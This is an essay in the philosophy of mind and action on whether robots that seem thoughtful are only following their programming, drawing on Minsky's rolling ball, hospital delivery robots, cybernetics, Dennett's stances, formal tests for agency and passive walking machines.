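# Does a ball rolling down a hill show that thoughtful-looking robots are only following their programming?

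## What does the comparison with a rolling ball claim?

Defenders of the rolling-ball argument, which belongs to the philosophy of mind and action, compare a robot that appears to think with a ball rolling down a hill. The ball swerves round stones as if it were looking for a way down, but gravity and the shape of the ground account for every turn, and nobody credits the ball with a purpose. They argue that a robot that swerves round people in a corridor differs only in having more parts. In their view, its makers fixed in advance how it would respond, and what looks like thoughtfulness is only the result of that design.

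The ball comes from Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence research, who used it in *The Society of Mind* (1986). In section 7.9, *Intentions*, he remarks that a ball on a slope seems to try to get round whatever lies in its path, and that someone who knew nothing of gravity might suppose it had the goal of getting down. We know better, he writes: "the impression of intention is only in the watcher's mind." He then turns to Builder, the block-stacking system that serves as the book's running example. Take away Builder's blocks and it reaches out and gets them back; knock over its tower and it builds another. It seems to want a tower. But once we know how Builder works, Minsky says, it looks a good deal like the ball, since all it ever does is find another block and set it on the pile. (He does not stop there, and goes on to ask what a machine needs before we can say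 that it has a goal.)

People readily see intention in moving objects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* entry cites 1944 work by the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel on our habit of reading desires and beliefs into animated shapes. Hamlin, Wynn and Bloom (2007), whose experiment appears in a Macmillan textbook figure, showed viewers a ball that moved part of the way up a hill and rolled back. Infants and adults took it to be trying and failing to reach the top. They saw a triangle that pushed the ball from below as helping it, and a cube that pushed it down as hindering it. So the impression that a robot is thoughtful is weak evidence that it is. But the impression is no evidence that the robot isn't thoughtful, because we also read intention into the movements of cats and other people, and we are often right.

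### A robot in a blocked corridor

Hospitals already use robots that seem thoughtful. Machine Design's *Robots Making Rounds* describes the TUG, a courier robot from the Pittsburgh company Aethon, which stops when its sensors detect an obstacle, announces "Waiting to proceed" and steers round it. Potaro, a transport robot that Toyota has tried out in its own hospital, slows down and gives way to people who cross in front of it, which we would call considerate in a human porter. According to Toyota's *Coexistence With the In-Hospital Transport Robot Potaro*, it starts to change course about six metres before it passes someone coming the other way.

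For example, a robot of this kind might be carrying blood samples when it reaches a junction where visitors fill the corridor ahead and a trolley blocks the side passage. The robot stops, turns on the spot, and waits. When a nurse wheels the trolley away, the robot takes the side passage. A bystander might well say that it noticed the problem, gave people a moment to move, and then thought of another way.

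Macenski, Martín and colleagues (2020), in *The Marathon 2*, describe Navigation2, a free navigation package for mobile robots that would produce this scene. Its top level is a behaviour tree, a branching list of steps and fallbacks that the software works through in a set order. Once a second, a planner searches a map for the shortest route to the destination. The map is a grid on which the software marks obstacles from the sensors' readings. A separate controller turns the chosen route into wheel movements. If the planner finds no route, the software wipes the remembered obstacles from the map, in case the sensors were wrong, and tries again. If that fails too, it clears all its maps, spins the robot in place, and finally has it wait for whatever is in the way to move. At the junction, no route existed while the trolley stood there, so the fallbacks ran. Once the trolley had gone, the next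 search found the route through the side passage.

The details can be inspected too. *A formal implementation of Behavior Trees to act in robotics* (2025) reproduces one of the system's scripts, which searches for a route once per second, includes a five-second wait, and allows up to six retries. *From the Desks of ROS Maintainers* (2023) describes another version, in which the planner searches again only if the old route has expired, someone has set a new destination, or an obstacle has made the route unusable.

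All this works well among people. Macenski and colleagues ran two robots on a Spanish university campus for 22.8 hours and 37.4 miles without a collision. The robots used their fallbacks 168 times, mostly because a crowd had blocked the way or the robot had lost track of its position. When a crowd was in the way, the robot often paused until the students had moved.

A *policy* is the rule, written or learned, that determines what a robot does from what it senses; the behaviour tree and its planner make up a written policy. A *designer-set constraint* is anything the makers fix in advance: the body, the sensors, the written rules, the limits on action, and, for a robot that learns, the training data and training objective. On the campus, the team limited both robots to 0.45 metres per second, although one could do 1.0 and the other 1.5. A student might have mistaken the effect of this limit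 for caution in a crowd. The waiting also came from the engineers' choices. *Category Theory for Autonomous Robots* (2023) calls the fallbacks ad hoc solutions that draw on the engineers' experience, and criticises them for offering no clear rationale for what the robot does. A defender of the rolling-ball argument will attribute any patience at the junction to the engineers.

### The argument in steps

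Set out in full, the argument runs as follows.

1. Slope, gravity and the ball's own shape fully explain the ball's path.
2. Program, body and surroundings fully explain the robot's behaviour.
3. Where factors of this sort fully explain a behaviour, no thought goes into it.
4. So no thought goes into the robot's behaviour, and its thoughtfulness is only apparent.

The conclusion follows from steps 2 and 3 without the ball. The ball is meant to make step 3 plausible by giving an example of something that can be fully explained and doesn't think at all. But one ball cannot show that the full explanation is the reason it doesn't think. A ball also has no sensors, memory or map, and the lack of any of these might be the reason.

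Step 3 is also very general. If "factors of this sort" includes every physical cause, the step applies to people too, assuming brains, bodies and surroundings fully explain what people do. A defender must then either accept that nobody thinks or say what is special about a robot's program. The natural answer is that someone else put the program there.

In many versions of the argument, the robot lacks agency as well as thought. Agency is the capacity to act, as opposed to merely moving or being moved. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* entry gives the examples of ants building a nest and a cat stalking a bird, which act in a sense that a fire burning a log does not. According to the rolling-ball argument, the robot does not act in this sense either.

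How much the comparison counts against the robot being an agent depends on the account of agency. In the broadest sense, anything that brings about changes in other things is an agent, including the ball. On the account that has dominated recent philosophy, an agent acts intentionally and for reasons, and its desires, beliefs and intentions cause what it does. A 2009 account by Barandiaran and colleagues, discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is less demanding in one way, since it counts bacteria as agents even though they have no mental picture of a goal. It still excludes robots, because they do not maintain themselves through a metabolism, not because they are programmed.

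Some philosophers divide agency into levels rather than treating it as all or nothing. Facal (2026), in *Comparative Perspectives on Agency*, reports a symposium at which the philosopher Jeff Sebo distinguished minimal, intentional and rational agency. Minimal agency is adaptive, goal-directed behaviour. Intentional agency adds beliefs and desires, and rational agency adds the ability to reflect on them and revise them. On such a scheme, someone could accept that the delivery robot pursues a goal and still deny that it believes anything.

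Rainer Rehak, a researcher at the Weizenbaum Institute in Berlin, makes the argument about AI systems in general in *AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise* (2025). He holds that agency requires an intention of one's own, an internal representation of the situation, the possibility of a different outcome, a moment of conscious decision and, ultimately, responsibility. He argues that AI systems fall short because they get their intentions from outside and behave deterministically. ChatGPT can give different replies to the same question, but Rehak attributes this variation to its developers' decisions, since they built in the randomness. Manufacturers also modify systems that fail to serve their purpose, which in his view underlines that the systems are tools. His claim excludes artificial general intelligence, which he does not think exists. He also worries that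 talk of machine agency draws attention away from the companies and authorities that build and deploy the systems.

*The Blue-Minimizing Robot*, an essay on an online forum, makes a similar argument about an imaginary robot whose makers may have programmed it to attack terrorists in blue uniforms. It argues that the goal belonged to the makers and that the robot only executes behaviour. But the essay introduces a series that later covers theories that treat *people* as executors of behaviour, so its author seems willing to take step 3 much further than Rehak does.

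### Traceability, determinism and design

Rehak's case combines three claims that usually go together. The first, traceability, is that we can follow the robot's behaviour back to something its makers built in. The second, determinism, is that earlier conditions fix what the robot does. The third, design, is that somebody meant the robot to behave this way.

Determinism needs the most care because the word has several uses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism* entry defines it roughly as the thesis that the state of the world at one time, together with the laws of nature, fixes everything that happens later. Engineers often mean something much narrower. Macenski and colleagues list determinism among the needs of a commercial robot, by which they partly mean that each component starts up and shuts down through a known series of states. Rehak appears to mean that the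 same input gives the same output. A program could have that property even if the general thesis were false.

A deterministic system can also be hard to predict. On an idealised billiard table with a rounded obstacle in the middle, Newton's laws determine the ball's path exactly. But each bounce off the obstacle magnifies small differences in direction, so after several bounces two nearly identical shots follow very different paths.

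A stone rolling down a hillside is an example of determinism alone, at least in the usual Newtonian picture. Earlier conditions fix its path, but nobody designed the stone or built anything into it.

Suppose that engineers have the delivery robot choose between two equally short detours by reading a source of physical noise, and that nothing earlier determines the reading. They designed the robot to choose this way, and we can find the line of code, but if it goes left, nothing determined in advance that it would. In his answer about ChatGPT, Rehak is right that developers chose to add the randomness, but he is then arguing from traceability and design rather than determinism.

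A robot's behaviour can also be traced to its program when nobody designed that behaviour. Occasionally on the campus, a student stood exactly on a point that the robot was heading for, and the team had to ask the student to move. Macenski and colleagues attribute this to the application they had written for the test, which made no allowance for an occupied target. The delay came from the program, but nobody planned it. That explanation would hold whether or not the world is deterministic.

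A device designed to produce random digits from radioactive decay is an example of design alone. Nothing its makers built in determines that a particular digit will be a seven, and on an indeterministic reading of quantum mechanics, nothing earlier determines it either. Philosophers who base their argument on design can therefore accept that a machine may surprise its makers. *Machine Intentions*, a paper by the philosopher Don Berkich, sets out the view that a machine's agency derives at most from its designer's, even when the machine surprises the designer.

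Even a ball's motion may not always be deterministic. In 2003 the philosopher of physics John Norton described a ball at rest on top of a frictionless dome of a particular shape. Newton's laws allow the ball to stay there for ever, but they also allow it to start sliding at any moment and in any direction. Some philosophers doubt that the dome is a proper Newtonian system. If it is, nothing determines when the ball starts sliding, and nobody would think the ball any more thoughtful for that. So determinism cannot be the whole reason we deny thought to balls, though it might still be enough to rule out agency in something more complicated.

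### Where the behaviour came from and what produces it now

"It is only pre-programmed" can mean that the robot's makers put the behaviour there (the origin reading), or that nothing goes on inside the robot as it acts except steps too simple to count as thought (the mechanism reading). The rolling-ball argument needs the mechanism reading, because its conclusion is about what happens inside the robot. Facts about who wrote the code directly support only the origin reading.

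Engineers could program one more robot to roll forward for forty seconds and then turn left, and another to search a map for the shortest open route. In a particular building, the second robot might also roll forward for forty seconds and turn left. Both are pre-programmed in the sense that engineers wrote their programs. But if a trolley blocks the left-hand passage, the robot with the timer runs into it, while the robot with the map turns back. The two worked differently inside even when they moved identically, and we could not have learned this from knowing who programmed them.

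A route search can also run in the same way on maps that were made differently. Aethon's engineers map a hospital before the TUG starts work there, whereas the campus team used software that builds a map from sensor readings.

The same is true of people. A girl who says that seven times eight is fifty-six learned it from a teacher, but that doesn't settle whether she is working it out or reciting it. Facal reports that Sebo warned the symposium against holding AI to stricter standards than humans, who are also shaped by biology and upbringing.

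*Deflating Deflationism* (2025) examines the move from origin to mechanism in the case of language models. Someone explains a model's behaviour by its training history and concludes that we need not credit the model with mental states. This works only if the historical explanation competes with the mental one and is better. Sometimes they do not compete, so the history gives no reason to reject the mental explanation. Where they do, the usual argument is that if the history explains everything, parsimony makes mental states an unnecessary extra. *Deflating Deflationism* replies that such histories explain too little to win on those grounds. The same objection applies to the robot at the hospital junction. "The engineers wrote it that way" explains why the robot can cope with a blockage at all, but an explanation of why it took the side passage this morning has to mention the map, the trolley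 and the search.

A defender of the comparison can accept this and drop the appeal to the robot's history. Anyone can read the robot's software and check whether any step in it (the search, the wiped map, the five-second wait) is a thought. Minsky compares Builder to the ball in this way, by looking at how Builder works and not at who made it. This argument is better than the one from origins, but it too depends on an assumption, that a process made up of thoughtless steps cannot itself be thinking.

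## What separates a rolling ball from something that pursues a goal?

Engineers can combine thoughtless steps in many ways, and some of the resulting machines seem to pursue goals, whether or not any of them thinks. A rolling ball doesn't seem to, at least once we know about gravity. The difference is surprisingly hard to state, but a small example helps.

### A ball and a cart on the same track

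Suppose a track starts at a height of 5 centimetres, runs down into a dip at 3, rises to a hump at 4, and drops to 1 at the far end. If someone releases a ball at the top and friction is heavy, as it would be if the track lay in syrup, the ball creeps down into the dip and stays there.

Newton's law sets the ball's mass times its acceleration equal to the pull along the slope minus the drag. In syrup the ball hardly accelerates, so pull and drag nearly balance. Drag grows with speed, so on a gentle slope the ball's speed is proportional to minus the slope:

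dx/dt = −k · dh/dx

Here x is the distance along the track, h is the height at that distance, and k is a constant that gets smaller as the syrup gets thicker. If k is 5 centimetres per second, then where the track drops 2 centimetres in every 10, the ball moves forward at 1 centimetre per second. Where the track rises 1 centimetre in every 10, on the near side of the hump, the ball moves backwards at half a centimetre per second. Multiplying the speed by the slope gives the rate at which the ball's height changes, −k(dh/dx)². A square is never negative, so the ball never gains height. It can't climb from a height of 3 to 4, so it can't reach 1.

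The equation leaves out momentum, which we can ignore only because the drag is so strong. In air, a ball released at 5 might go straight over the hump at 4 and finish at the far end, as long as it loses less energy to friction than it takes to lift the ball 1 centimetre. So reaching the lowest point doesn't show that something was aiming for it. The equation also has no term for the far end. The ball's speed depends on the slope where the ball is, whatever the shape of the rest of the track.

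A small motorised cart on the same track could have the list of heights 5, 3, 4, 1 in its memory and a program that finds the lowest number and drives to that point. From the dip at 3, the cart would climb to 4, where the ball in syrup would slide back, and then go down to 1. The list is an *internal model*, a state inside a system that stands for parts of its surroundings or for outcomes, and that the system uses to select what to do. A cart with a shorter list, covering only its own height and those of the neighbouring points, would do no better than the ball. At 3, it would find 5 on one side and 4 on the other, so it would stay there.

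The model can also be wrong. If someone raises the far end from 1 to 6 and doesn't update the list, the cart will drive to what is now the highest point on the track. The ball can't make this mistake, because it has no record of the track.

An engineer could point to a difference between the cart and the ball, even though nobody would call the cart thoughtful. The difference doesn't depend on which of them has a maker.

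### Builder and the difference-engine

Minsky draws a similar distinction. He counts persistence as one ingredient of having a goal, and Builder keeps working on its tower. But the ball persists too, and he writes in *Intentions* that neither the ball nor Builder has any sense of where it wants to go. The missing ingredient is "some image or description of a wanted or desired state." Before we agree that Builder wants a tower, he says, we should make sure that it contains something like a description of one.

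Minsky calls a machine with both ingredients a *difference-engine*. In *Difference-Engines*, the section just before, he gives three requirements. The machine must contain a description of the desired situation. It must have subagents (small component processes) that are triggered by differences between the desired and actual situations. Each subagent's actions must tend to reduce the difference that triggered it. He credits Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon with first studying these principles, in the late 1950s. Their General Problem Solver, as he describes it in the later *Intentions and Goals*, lists the differences between its descriptions of the present and the desired future, picks the most serious, and applies a technique to it.

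For example, a difference-engine might hold a description of three stacked blocks while two are stacked and the third lies on the table. The missing block sets off a subagent that fetches it. If a child knocks the tower over, the machine finds more differences to correct, but the description stays the same. According to Minsky, Builder has no such description, and its towers need not match anything.

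The real robot behind Builder may have been closer to a difference-engine. According to *Examining the Society of Mind*, Minsky, his collaborator Seymour Papert and their students built a machine in the late 1960s with a camera and a robotic hand, to look at a structure made of children's blocks and build a copy. The machine presumably needed some record of the structure it was copying, so it probably had more of a goal, in Minsky's sense, than the Builder he compares to the ball.

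Minsky then asks whether difference-engines "really" want anything. He calls the question futile because, in his view, it depends on a distinction that exists only in an observer's mind. We can think of the ball as a passive object pushed by forces, but he says we can predict its path just as perfectly by describing it as a difference-engine whose goal is to reduce its own energy. He credits the eighteenth-century physicist Jean Le Rond d'Alembert with showing this but names none of d'Alembert's works, so we have only Minsky's word for the attribution.

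The physical claim needs qualifying. Without friction, a ball's total energy stays the same as it rolls, because it gains as much energy from motion as it loses from height. In syrup, the ball does steadily lose energy. But if its goal were to minimize its energy, it would be pursuing that goal badly, since it sits at a height of 3 when there is a spot at a height of 1 just beyond the hump. The goal that correctly predicts its path is "never go uphill", which just restates the equation.

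Minsky also applies his requirements more loosely than he states them. A difference-engine must *contain* a description of the desired situation. We can describe the ball as if it had such a description, but we wouldn't find one by cutting it open. The cart's list is in its memory, where an engineer can read it and change it. On Minsky's own account, then, we can check whether a machine contains a description of the outcome it brings about. That question is separate from whether the word "really" matters, and he may well be right that it doesn't.

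This might not have bothered him much. He thought words should serve our purposes, and he valued talk of goals because it replaces cumbersome descriptions of machinery with simple ones. He also accepted that his scheme doesn't cover everything people mean by having a goal.

### Romeo, the frog and the torpedo

Nearly a century before Minsky, the psychologist William James asked in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890, reprinted 1918) what happens when something is in the way. Iron filings fly to a magnet, but if a card covers the magnet's poles, they press against the card and never go round it. Romeo also moves straight towards Juliet while the way is clear, but if someone builds a wall between them, he climbs it or finds another way. Air bubbles rising through water stay trapped under an upturned jar, whereas a frog trapped there swims about until it finds the rim and gets out.

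James's point is that the filings follow a fixed path and arrive or not depending on accidents, whereas Romeo has a fixed end and can vary his path to it. Romeo's behaviour is *goal-directed*, meaning that it keeps tending towards an outcome and changes its route when the usual one is blocked. James went further and treated pursuing future ends and choosing the means to them as the mark of a mind.

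The ball is like the filings. It gets around a stone only if the slope leads it around, and if it gets stuck in a hollow, it stays there. The delivery robot at the blocked junction is more like Romeo, because it kept the same destination after its first route failed.

But passing this test may take much less than a mind like Romeo's. James describes a headless frog that wipes acid off its right knee with its right foot. If that foot has been amputated, the frog will often use its left. James reports that Pflüger and Lewes inferred from this that the frog had acted for a purpose all along, since a mere trigger mechanism would only have waved the stump. He declined to say whether they were right. Elsewhere he compares the precise movements of a frog with only its spinal cord intact to those of a jumping-jack when someone pulls the string. So even if flexible pursuit separates frogs from bubbles,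 it may not be enough for thought.

In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow tried to define purpose without first settling what a mind is. Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, traces their essay to Wiener and Bigelow's wartime work on a device meant to predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. The device was not a success, but the work led Wiener to think of purpose as closing the gap between the present state and a desired one.

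In their 1943 paper "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology", Arturo Rosenblueth, Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow denied that all machines have purposes. People design a clock for a purpose, but its movement isn't directed towards any final condition. A gun can be fired at a target or at random, so seeking a target isn't part of how it works. They argued that a homing torpedo does have an intrinsic purpose. It uses *negative feedback*, which means that signals from the target show how far off course it is, and the mechanism steers to reduce the error. If the machine overshoots and then overcorrects, it can swing more and more widely and miss. This reminded them of patients with damage to the cerebellum, who spill a glass of water as they bring it to their mouths.

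They would exclude the ball at an earlier stage, as *passive*, because it doesn't supply the energy for its own movement. This seems the wrong reason, because their own examples of passive behaviour include a bird's soaring flight, and a soaring bird may well be looking for food.

Feedback is a better way to distinguish something that pursues a goal from a rolling ball, although the equations alone don't settle the question. Near the bottom of the dip, the track curves like a shallow bowl, so its slope is proportional to the distance from the bottom. The ball's equation then makes its velocity proportional to minus that distance. An engineer who wanted a cart to stop at the same point could use the same rule, with velocity proportional to minus the error. But the cart would need a sensor to measure the error and a motor that responds to the measurement, while nothing in the ball measures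 its distance from the bottom. The engineer can also change where the cart stops by changing one stored number, but changing where the ball settles requires reshaping the track.

Rosenblueth and colleagues defined purposeful behaviour as behaviour that "may be interpreted" as directed at a goal, and they admitted that this definition was vague. They held that purpose in this sense is compatible with determinism, so a homing torpedo could be fully deterministic and still have a purpose that a falling bomb lacks.

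### Choosing the better explanation

The words "may be interpreted" leave much to the interpreter, and the philosopher Daniel Dennett built an account of goals around the different ways we can explain the same object. From the *physical stance*, we predict what it will do from its material and the laws of physics. From the *design stance*, we predict that it will work as its makers intended. From the *intentional stance*, we treat it as a rational agent and predict that it will do whatever best serves its desires, given its beliefs. Someone could explain the delivery robot's turn into the side passage by the currents in its motors, by its behaviour tree, or by saying that it wanted to reach the laboratory and believed the corridor was blocked. Dennett judges the last explanation by how useful it is.

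Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned two of these stances into a calculation. They call a system a *device* if we describe it by a rule from inputs to outputs, and an *agent* if we describe it by a goal that it tries to achieve. They start from even odds and then compare how well each kind of description predicts what the system does:

P(agent | path) = P(path | agent) / [P(path | agent) + P(path | device)]

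To test this, they moved a yellow triangle round a grid containing walls and four coloured balloons. Each device description was a rule that gave the next move based on the last move and the contents of the cell ahead. Six kinds of cell and four possible last moves make 24 situations, so there are about 280 trillion rules that always give the same move in the same situation. The device descriptions also allowed for occasional departures from the rule. In each agent description, the triangle was heading for one of the balloons and usually took a step along a quickest route.

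The scores are negative logarithms of the probability that each kind of description gave to the path, so a lower score means a better prediction.

| What the triangle did | Device score | Agent score | Better description |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | Device |
| Went straight to a balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | Agent |
| Took 66 steps to a balloon 36 steps away | 83.53 | 72.04 | Agent |
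| Headed for one balloon, then for another | 64.49 | 30.30 | Agent |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | Device, by a small margin |

On the straight path to a balloon, the scores differed by 6.85, which means odds of about 940 to 1 in favour of an agent. The odds were even higher for the clumsy path of 66 steps, because the balloon was hard to reach and a simple rule was unlikely to get there by luck.

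The results depend on which goals the observer allows agents to have and whether agents can switch between them. For the triangle that switched targets, the agent description did well only because Orseau and colleagues let agents switch goals. When they didn't, its score was 92.14 and the device description won. In another run, the triangle turned right whenever it met a wall. People might say that it wanted to avoid walls, but the calculation favoured the device description. However, the only goals included in the calculation were the four balloons, so it didn't test avoiding walls as a goal.

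They also discuss three of Dennett's examples. Saying that a falling stone wants to reach the ground doesn't explain why it follows a parabola, so physics predicts its motion better. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "heat when it's too cold" and "keep the room near the chosen temperature" are about equally simple. The third example is the network that proposes moves in AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program. When used without searching through future moves, the network only reacts to the board. Yet a mechanical description of it would be a vast list of numbers, while "it wants to win at Go" is short and predicts well.

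The AlphaGo example is awkward for the rolling-ball argument. Someone could in principle explain the network's play mechanically by following every number in it, but the description in terms of a goal is still more useful. A defender may reply that this usefulness is only a fact about us. Orseau and colleagues accept part of this, since they call the probability subjective and dependent on the observer's background knowledge. They also show that for an observer with unlimited computing power, the device description can never do worse than the agent description by more than a fixed amount, because the observer can write a device rule that includes a planner and add the goal to it. They propose avoiding this by penalising descriptions for the computing time they need. But the result also suggests that "device" and "agent" may not exclude each other, since a rule that includes a planner fits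 both descriptions.

On the track, their method would favour describing the ball in syrup as a device, because "go downhill" predicts where it stops and "go to the lowest point" doesn't. The cart is harder to classify, because "always drive forward" predicts all three of its moves, from 5 to 3 to 4 to 1, as well as any goal does. We would have to change the track to tell whether the cart has a goal or just a stuck accelerator.

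### Changing what actions lead to

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) use this kind of change to define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. They object that a method like Orseau's considers only what a system actually does. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is in an ideal position to stop the water, but it would stay there if the pipe were wider.

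Their main example is a mouse on the middle one of three squares. It chooses to go left or right, but because of ice it ends up on the side it chose only 75 per cent of the time. The cheese is on the right with a probability of 90 per cent and otherwise on the left. If the mouse chooses right, it gets the cheese 70 per cent of the time (0.75 × 0.9 plus 0.25 × 0.1), and if it chooses left, 30 per cent. If an experimenter changes the probability that the cheese is on the right to 10 per cent, these percentages swap, and a mouse that has learned of the change, perhaps over many trials, will start choosing left. The same happens if the ice gets so bad that the mouse usually slides the wrong way.

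A second step identifies what the mouse is after. The experimenter breaks the link between where the mouse ends up and whether it gets any cheese. If the mouse then stops adjusting to changes in the ice, its position mattered to it only as a way to get cheese. Kenton and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, a procedure built from such experiments correctly identifies which parts of a system are decisions and which are the goals those decisions serve. One assumption is that every agent always makes the best available choice, but real mice and people sometimes don't.

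We can run the same test on the track by raising the far end from 1 to 6, this time updating the cart's list. The lowest point is now the dip at 3, so the cart stops there. The ball in syrup also stops at 3, as it did before. Only the cart has changed its behavior in response to the change beyond the hump. A cart that always drives forward would climb to 6.

The test excludes some machines that people often describe as having goals. If someone rewired a heater to cool the room, an existing thermostat would still switch it on when the room was cold, making the room colder. The thermostat by itself therefore isn't an agent on this account. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the heater, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat *together with the process that created it* as an agent. They say the same about reinforcement learning, in which a program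 learns a policy by trial and error from rewards. The training process counts as an agent because it would produce a different policy in a different environment. The finished policy generally doesn't, because it stays the same after training even if its actions start to have different effects.

A thermostat fails the test for pursuing a goal because it can't change its behaviour when told that the consequences of that behaviour have changed. Having a maker doesn't count against it, even though the simplest machines seem to get their goal-directedness from their makers, which looks like support for the rolling-ball argument. Humans pass because we usually do change our behaviour when told this, and a manufactured robot that did the same would also pass. Experiments can partly settle whether a finished policy could do so by planning internally, and researchers have looked for planning inside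 trained systems.

The delivery robot gets a mixed result. If a porter blocks the side passage and the sensors detect this, the next search finds another route, so the robot responds to a change in where its movements would lead. But if a mechanic swapped the wires so that the command for a left turn produced a right turn, the planner would presumably keep issuing the same commands, much as the thermostat would. The robot adapts to the kinds of change that its map can represent. A critic can also object that a new route is not a new policy, because the robot has one fixed rule that takes the map and sensor readings as inputs, and only the inputs have changed.

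Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that their results depend on which variables an investigator includes in the model. If the model of the mouse leaves out the cheese, their procedure identifies the mouse's position as its goal. In another example, a robot and the person it helps have exactly the same goal, and the procedure wrongly treats them as a single agent.

### Agency relative to a frame

In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue that this kind of dependence can't be avoided. They start from four conditions, taken largely from Barandiaran and colleagues' account of agency: a system must have a boundary, be the source of its own actions, have a goal, and adapt its actions in light of that goal. They argue that deciding whether a system meets each condition requires a further choice, and they call the four choices together a *reference frame*.

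The first choice is where to draw the system's boundary. A person feeling their way with a stick might count as one system that includes the stick, or as a person holding a tool. Citing Kenton's own admission, they argue that whether a system is the source of its actions also depends on the choice of causal variables. Someone has to choose those variables before testing even the cases that seem clear, such as a wall being knocked over by a wrecking ball or a bird moving itself by flapping its wings.

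Goals are harder still, because we can describe anything with outputs as if it had one. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees could have the goal of doing so. A rock could have the goal of rolling downhill, or of convincing everyone who sees it that it is a rock. To dismiss these goals as meaningless, we need some principle, such as Dennett's appeal to usefulness, and we can't get one from behaviour alone. A policy that gives different outputs for different inputs looks adaptive if we count any change of output, but rigid if we notice that it always gives the same output for the same input. The critic makes this second point about the robot's route.

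If Abel and colleagues are right, no line between the ball and the robot holds in every frame. But they describe their argument as purely philosophical, and they don't define a reference frame mathematically or give a proof. They call the choice of frame arbitrary but also suggest that we might choose frames by how well they help us predict or explain. If some frames do this much better than others, the choice is arbitrary only in the sense that we don't have to care about prediction.

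A difference can depend on the frame of reference and still be real. Whether a passenger is moving depends on whether we measure from the train or the platform, but two passengers walking towards each other are getting closer in both frames. If we put the boundary at the outer surface of both the ball and the cart, and count a change of course as adaptation only when an updated record shows a different outcome, the cart adapts and the ball doesn't. We would have to change what counts as adaptation to put them in the same category.

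Both a looser and a stricter definition of adaptation create problems. If any change of output counts as adaptation, the ball qualifies because its speed changes with the slope, but so does nearly everything else that moves. If a system must change its whole rule, the robot doesn't qualify because its program stays the same. But if someone's brain and surroundings fix what they do, we could count their memories among the inputs and say that they also follow a single unchanging rule. A defender of the rolling-ball argument who relies on the stricter standard needs to explain why it disqualifies the robot but not the nurse who moved the trolley.

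## How much thoughtful-looking behaviour can a fixed design produce?

Some simple machines support the rolling-ball argument better than a ball does. Engineers have used very few parts to build machines that walk like people, head for a light, or seem to get hungry, and we can trace almost every movement to the part that causes it. The simplest of these machines have no sensors or program.

### Walking with nothing in control

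In *Passive Dynamic Walking* (1990), the engineer Tad McGeer studied two-legged machines that walk by gravity and the swing of their legs. His interest began with a toy that waddles down a shallow slope, rocking sideways so that each foot clears the ground.

He starts with a wagon wheel that has lost its rim and rolls on the ends of its spokes. Each time a spoke hits the ground, the wheel loses some of its energy of motion. On level ground it grinds to a halt, but on a slope gravity makes up the loss. Suppose the slope adds 1 joule per step and the wheel keeps 80 per cent of its energy at each impact:

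energy after next impact = 0.8 × (energy now + 1)

A wheel that starts with 9 joules will have 8 after one impact, then 7.2, then 6.56. A wheel that starts with 1 joule and gets over its first spoke will have 1.6, then 2.08. Both are approaching 4 joules, where each impact removes as much energy as the slope added. The wheel therefore returns to its usual speed after a push, although nothing in it measures speed.

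McGeer then replaces the wheel with two stiff legs, hinged at the hip, with curved feet shaped like pieces of the rim. One leg rolls forward over its foot while the other swings through like a pendulum. When one leg is angled as far forward as the other is back, the front foot lands and the legs switch roles.

In an ideal version, the feet are so large that they are true sections of a wheel, and nearly all the weight is at the hip. For the swap to be smooth, the swinging leg must start and finish the step turning at the same rate as the rolling leg. If T is the time a step takes and ω is the pendulum frequency of the swinging leg in radians per second, this requires

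cos(ωT) + (2/ωT) sin(ωT) = −1

McGeer's solution is ωT = 4.058, so a step takes about 65 per cent of the time of a full pendulum swing. The equation doesn't include step length, so the machine takes long and short steps in the same time, and it keeps this rhythm without a clock.

Whether the walker works depends on how its legs are built. With point feet, it needs a fairly steep slope. Larger feet waste less energy, and in the ideal case the machine could walk on level ground. If a leg's weight is too close to the hip, the leg swings forward too slowly to break the fall. A little friction at the hip can also stop the machine walking, and moving the legs' weight forwards or backwards by a few millimetres noticeably changes how it behaves.

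McGeer's test machine walked at 0.46 metres per second down a slope that fell 2.5 centimetres in every metre. He calculated that after a small disturbance, an error in its speed would shrink by 30 per cent per step, leaving less than 3 per cent after ten steps. If the disturbance changed the length of its stride, its steps would alternate between too long and too short as the error shrank. Someone watching might well think the machine had stumbled and was regaining its balance.

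One stiff-legged walking machine used tiny motors to lift its feet, which would otherwise have scuffed the ground as they swung. The motors wasted about 3 joules a step, while the walk itself used only 0.2. Collins, Wisse and Ruina (2001) built a walker with no motors that bent its knees and swung its arms. It was 85 centimetres tall, weighed 4.8 kilograms, and walked at 0.51 metres per second down a slope of 3.1 degrees. Gravity supplied all of its power, which was 1.3 watts (its weight multiplied by the rate at which it lost height).

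People sometimes objected that such machines were irrelevant to human walking because they depended on a slope. Collins, Ruina and colleagues (2005) answered by building three robots that walked on level ground. In the Cornell University robot, the landing of the right foot triggers a push from the left ankle, and vice versa. Its only sensors detect contact with the ground, and its motors receive only on and off signals, once per step. It weighs 13 kilograms and uses 11 watts at 0.4 metres per second. Its cost of transport, which is its power divided by the product of its weight and speed, is about 0.2, the same as a person's. Collins and colleagues estimated 3.2 for Honda's humanoid robot Asimo, which controlled its joint angles throughout each step.

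These robots support the claim that a lifelike walk needs hardly any control. Collins and colleagues took them as a sign that steady human walking might also need only simple control, with the shape of the body producing much of the motion. But a woman whose legs swing like pendulums may still have thought carefully about where she is going. An explanation of how she walks is compatible with an explanation of why she is going there, and a robot's errand would also need its own explanation.

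### Walter's tortoises

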